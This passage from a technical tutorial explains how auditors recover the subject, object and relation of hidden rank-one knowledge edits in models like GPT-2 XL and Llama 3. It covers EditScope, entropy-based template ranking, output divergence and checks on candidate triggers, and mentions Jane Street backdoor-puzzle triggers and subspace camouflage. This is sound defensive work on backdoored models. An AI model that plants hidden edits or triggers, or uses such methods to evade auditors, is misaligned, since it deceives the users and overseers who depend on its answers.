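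The unrounded solution shows how high g can go, though it doesn't identify a subject. A researcher who made the edit knows that g is about 1 at the subject's name. An unconstrained search can choose the embeddings of that name, so if it has enough positions and still ends well below 1, it has got stuck. A high value is less informative, because real text may never come close to it. GPT-2 normalises each vector before the feed-forward block, so g is bounded, but the bound could still be many times the value at the name.

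The searcher can also replace the optimised vectors one at a time with the embedding of a neutral word and recompute g. If only the last two positions affect g, a short trigger is worth trying first. The name may still have more than two tokens, since one free vector may stand in for several.

Finally, the tokens nearest to each vector can be a shortlist for a search that swaps whole tokens. This search scores each candidate as real text, so rounding can't lower its score later. In Baeumel and colleagues' tests with 250 units, the right word was among the 20 nearest in 75 per cent of cases and was the nearest in 67 per cent.

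## Using the edit's output to narrow and check the search

The searches so far use the key direction, which comes from the row of the weight change. The column, r, encodes the new object. A searcher who can interpret r can use it to choose names to try and to check whether a high-scoring text changes the model's answer.

### Reading the new object from the weights

EditScope, the method that Youssef and colleagues developed to name the object, treats the edited matrix as the model's input. The auditor can't write a suitable prompt without knowing the subject, so the model always receives the same five dummy tokens, which have random embeddings. Only the edited matrix changes from one training example to the next:

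1. Make several hundred edits with known objects. Youssef and colleagues used 600 from 20 relations in CounterFact, and another 100 to decide when to stop training.
2. Put one of the edited matrices into the model and run it on the dummy tokens.
3. Adjust the other weights in that layer so that the model outputs the edit's new object. The edited matrix stays fixed.
4. Repeat this for all the edits, up to 100 times over. Then insert the suspect matrix and read the output.

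The test edits came from the same 20 relations and from 11 others. The table gives the percentage of objects that EditScope named correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Model | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
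| Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

The unseen relations probably share many objects with the seen ones, such as cities and countries, so accuracy could be lower for an object that never appeared in training.

One fixed input can bring out hundreds of edits with different key directions, probably because training changes the layer until the dummy tokens produce a key that partly activates most of the edits. The later layers would then turn r into a word. This explanation would fit Youssef and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when they trained a later layer instead of the edited one. The dummy tokens aren't a trigger, though, because they work only with the retrained weights.

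EditScope was less accurate on some other editing methods. For MEMIT edits, its accuracy on seen relations was 91 per cent in Qwen2.5 but 66 per cent in Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit, it was below 3 per cent in both models tested. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the weaker presence of the new object in the edited weights.

The auditor can run the trained system without the original version of the suspect matrix. But Youssef and colleagues made their training edits to an unedited model. An auditor with only the edited copy would have to make the training edits on top of the unknown edit, and nobody has tested whether that works.

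If both matrices are available, the auditor can also strengthen the edit until it affects ordinary prompts. An entrant tried this in a 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, though the hidden triggers in the puzzle's models came from training rather than rank-one edits. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that multiplying the warm-up model's weight difference by about five made it recite the golden ratio in words. The entrant guessed that the trigger was mathematical and found that questions about the digits of pi produced the same output. According to another entrant's account of the organisers' update, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but other mentions of pi often worked too.

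A ROME edit would probably need to be multiplied by much more than five. If an ordinary token in GPT-2 XL has a firing strength of about 0.0125, a factor of five gives that token only 6 per cent of r. Adding positive and negative multiples of the output direction u directly to the block's output would avoid this problem.

### From an object to possible subjects

Suppose the object is "Rome". An edit normally replaces the model's current answer, so the subject is probably not something that the model already places in Rome, such as the Colosseum. That still leaves millions of possible subjects, including buildings elsewhere, companies based in other cities, and people who were born or died outside Rome.

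The object is more useful for choosing which names to test than for shortening the list, because each name is so quick to test that a shorter list saves little time. If the object is "soccer", the auditor can start with athletes and, if none matches, add more obscure athletes before trying buildings or companies.

How much the object helps depends on how the editor chose it. Youssef and colleagues list one edit that makes Nissan the maker of the BMW 5 Series and another that makes Apple the maker of Core 2, an Intel processor. An auditor who tested products from rival companies would soon reach both. But they also list an edit that names Boryspil airport in Ukraine after Aristotle, though nothing about Aristotle suggests that airport, and one that gives the broadcaster Huw Edwards a job at McLaren. Even when "London" is known to mean the place, the relation is unclear, since one edit makes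 it the city where Bruce Fairbairn died and another makes it the headquarters of Majorette.

Someone who deliberately plants a false claim may have a motive that the false object hints at. These experiments can't show how often that hint would help with the search, because CounterFact's false objects are only for testing.

Also knowing the relation would narrow the list further, because "Rome" as a headquarters suggests an organisation and "Rome" as a birthplace suggests a person. Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict the relation from them, using 50 edits per relation. With five possible relations, it was right for 90 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 92 per cent in GPT-J and 79 per cent in Llama 3. With 30 relations, accuracy fell to 65, 57 and 27 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the baseline. The classifier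 can choose only among relations it has seen, so for Llama 3 its prediction is at best a weak hint.

The object may help most once the key search has produced a shortlist. If 50 names have similar cosines with k*, the auditor can put each one into a few sentences and look for the name that makes the edited model answer "Rome" when the original doesn't.

### Finding the relation for a proposed subject

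With a likely subject in hand, the auditor can work out which fact about it changed. Sun and colleagues do this by measuring how certain each model is about the next token. Their measure is entropy:

`H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)`

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain of one token and large when it spreads its probability over many. An edit trains the model to give the new object with great confidence, so entropy should fall most sharply on the edited question. Sun and colleagues put the subject into 1,000 sentence templates, run both models on each, and rank the templates by:

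`score = (H_before − H_after) / (H_after + ε)`

The constant ε = 10⁻⁹ only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score equals H_before / H_after − 1, so the method ranks templates by the ratio of the two entropies.

The true template was usually near the top but often not first. These are the results for MEMIT with 100 edits at a time:

| Model | CounterFact, first | CounterFact, top 20 | zsRE, first | zsRE, top 20 |
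|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50% | 99% | 32% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 51% | 94% | 33% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% | 97% | 8% | 55% |

Across the three models combined, the true template ranked first for 7 of the 15 single ROME edits on CounterFact and in the top 20 for all 15. On zsRE, it ranked first for 5 of 15 and in the top 20 for 12. A random ranking would put the true template first in 0.1 per cent of cases and in the top 20 in 2 per cent.

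Many templates are close paraphrases of each other, so a wrong first choice can still identify the relation. Enlarging the list to 10,000 templates, most of them written by a language model, lowered top-20 recall on CounterFact by at most two percentage points. But on zsRE, recall for Qwen2.5 fell from 63 to 52 per cent.

Comparing the edited model with the unedited one matters mainly for ranking the true template first. Ranking templates by lowest entropy in the edited model alone put the true one first in 31 to 37 per cent of CounterFact cases, but in the top 20 in 92 to 99 per cent.

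Once the auditor has the subject and the template, the unedited model can supply the old object. Sun and colleagues ran the complete attack on 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact. They recovered the old object from the first-ranked template in 32 to 35 per cent of cases, and from one of the top 20 templates in 74 to 81 per cent.

### When the wrong question ranks first

The edit about the band Anaal Nathrakh shows how a relation search can go wrong for a rare subject. The true template, "…, that was created in …", ranked only 17th. Higher-ranked templates included "The headquarters of … is in …" and "… was developed in …". Sun and colleagues conclude that the model treated the name as something with a location, such as a company or software, rather than as a band.

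This kind of error follows from where the edit acts. In a template that begins with the name, later words can't affect the key at the name's last token. The edit therefore fires equally strongly whether the sentence is about a headquarters or a founding place, and any difference in the answer arises later in the model. If the model has stored little information about the subject, it may give the new object a high probability as the answer to many questions of the same type.

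An auditor might still learn a lot from this ranking, which suggests that the edit attached a place to the name and shows which other questions the edit has affected. If the edited model now also gives the new place as the band's headquarters, that is a real side effect, even though the editor never wrote the headquarters sentence.

Another group of failures ranked between about 700th and 1,000th. Sun and colleagues call these "confused edits". They made the new object more likely but increased the model's overall entropy, so the score was negative.

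Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the model favours. If the original is certain of "Paris" and the edited model is equally certain of "Rome", the score is zero despite the complete change. This invented example for the Eiffel Tower shows how a well-known fact can lose to another question:

| Question about the Eiffel Tower | Entropy before | Entropy after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it located? | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9 |
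| Where are its headquarters? | 4.0 | 0.2 | 19 |
| What is its mother tongue? | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The edited question comes second because the model already gave the old answer a fairly high probability. An auditor who knows the new object, "Rome", could instead rank templates by how much the edit raises its probability. That should also catch confused edits, since the new object's probability rises in those too. Sun and colleagues did not test this ranking.

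### Finding the subject from outputs alone

The output can also identify the subject without any use of the key direction. As a baseline for their own attack, Sun and colleagues put every candidate name into the same sentence about a mother tongue, ran both models, and ranked the names by how much the predictions differed. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' next-token probabilities and M is their average, this is:

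`JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)`, where `KL(P‖M) = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / M(t))`

For single ROME edits, the right name came first in 29 of 30 cases. The one miss was a zsRE edit to Qwen2.5. The method worked even though most edits had nothing to do with languages.

The approach works much less well for batches. The table gives the lowest and highest recall across MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits on both datasets:

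| Model | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 96–98% | 85–96% | 86–96% |
| Llama 3 | 70–96% | 44–79% | 43–69% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80–90% | 54–68% | 51–59% |

The search by key direction found at least 93 per cent of the subjects in all these settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effects of many edits on the output overlap and become hard to separate.

For a single edit, comparing outputs is therefore a good second check. It requires only the two models' next-token probabilities, so an outsider without the weights can use it, and it doesn't require C. But it requires running both models in full for each name, whereas computing a key takes one run up to the edited layer. The tests used lists of only 2,000 names, and on a list of ten million, more unrelated names might produce large differences by chance.

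### Checking a candidate text

A name from a list, a passage from a corpus and a string from a gradient search all need the same checks before an auditor can call them triggers:

1. Measure the firing strength at every token, and note where it peaks. If its scale is unknown, compare the peak with the scores of ordinary text. Compute the cosine with k* at the same token.
2. Run both models on the text, followed by several questions, and compare their next-token probabilities.
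3. Remove the rank-one term and see whether the difference disappears.
4. Change the words around the suspected name, then the name itself, one detail at a time.
5. Shorten the text to the smallest part that still works.

For the second step, the auditor can compare a text's KL divergence with the values Youssef and colleagues measured. On the edited prompts, the divergence between the original and ROME-edited models averaged 6.0 in GPT-2 XL, 11.6 in GPT-J, 10.1 in Llama 3 and 9.0 in Qwen2.5. A text with a divergence of 0.1 probably doesn't contain the edited question, although it may still contain the subject. The auditor should compare probabilities rather than sampled answers, because two samples from the same model can differ by chance.

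If the rank-one edit is the only difference between the models, removing it restores the original, so the third step adds nothing to the second. That step is informative if someone also fine-tuned other weights. A more precise test removes the edit at a single token by subtracting σ(v·k)u from the block's output there. If the old answer returns, the edit was acting through that token; otherwise, other tokens contribute too, perhaps because the text repeats the name.

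Without the original matrix, the auditor can only remove the strongest components of the edited matrix, which is a less reliable test. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 components and counted how many different continuations each of 100 Wikipedia passages produced. The average was 2.46 in an edited GPT-J and 1.37 in an unedited one, so removing components changes some continuations even without an edit. Removal can also fail to undo the edit. Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after 13 components were removed.

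The fourth step is the same as for a corpus hit, and a real name should still trigger the edit in most ordinary sentences. The auditor should also vary the question, since the new answer may appear for only some relations.

To shorten a text, the auditor can test deleting each token in turn, make the deletion that reduces the firing strength least, and repeat until every further deletion would take the strength below, say, 80 per cent of its original value. A 20-token text needs at most 210 tests. The same neutral text should stay in front throughout. The procedure can stop too early if two tokens matter only together, so it is sensible to try deleting a few pairs at the end.

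### Texts that look like the answer but aren't

Gibberish from a gradient search can pass the first three checks and change the answer to "Rome" without identifying the subject. A low cosine with k* is the clearest warning. An optimised string is also likely to depend on its exact wording, whereas a name should work in many sentences. Nobody seems to have published an example of gibberish that triggers a ROME edit at full strength, so we don't know how often this happens.

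Relatives of the subject are harder to rule out because their keys can overlap with k*. A relative may have a fairly high cosine, work in many sentences and shift the answer towards the new object. The auditor can test whether a candidate is only a relative by scoring others of the same kind. If Kobe Bryant has a firing strength of 0.3, scoring other basketball players should show whether one of them reaches 1. This comparison fails against subspace camouflage, because the decoys can fire more strongly than the subject.

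A text can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the edit. A passage about Italian history makes "Rome" more likely in any model, so the auditor has to compare the edited model with the original on the same text. If the two differ only by the rank-one edit, any difference in their predictions must come from tokens with nonzero firing strength. In a long passage, the difference could be the combined effect of hundreds of weak firings, with no single trigger.

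A change in a model's output can look convincing even when it is unrelated to the intended trigger. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that a model repeatedly wrote insecure password checks after the instruction "Current year: 2025.", but not when the year was 2026. It also reports that the organisers' intended trigger for that model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid.
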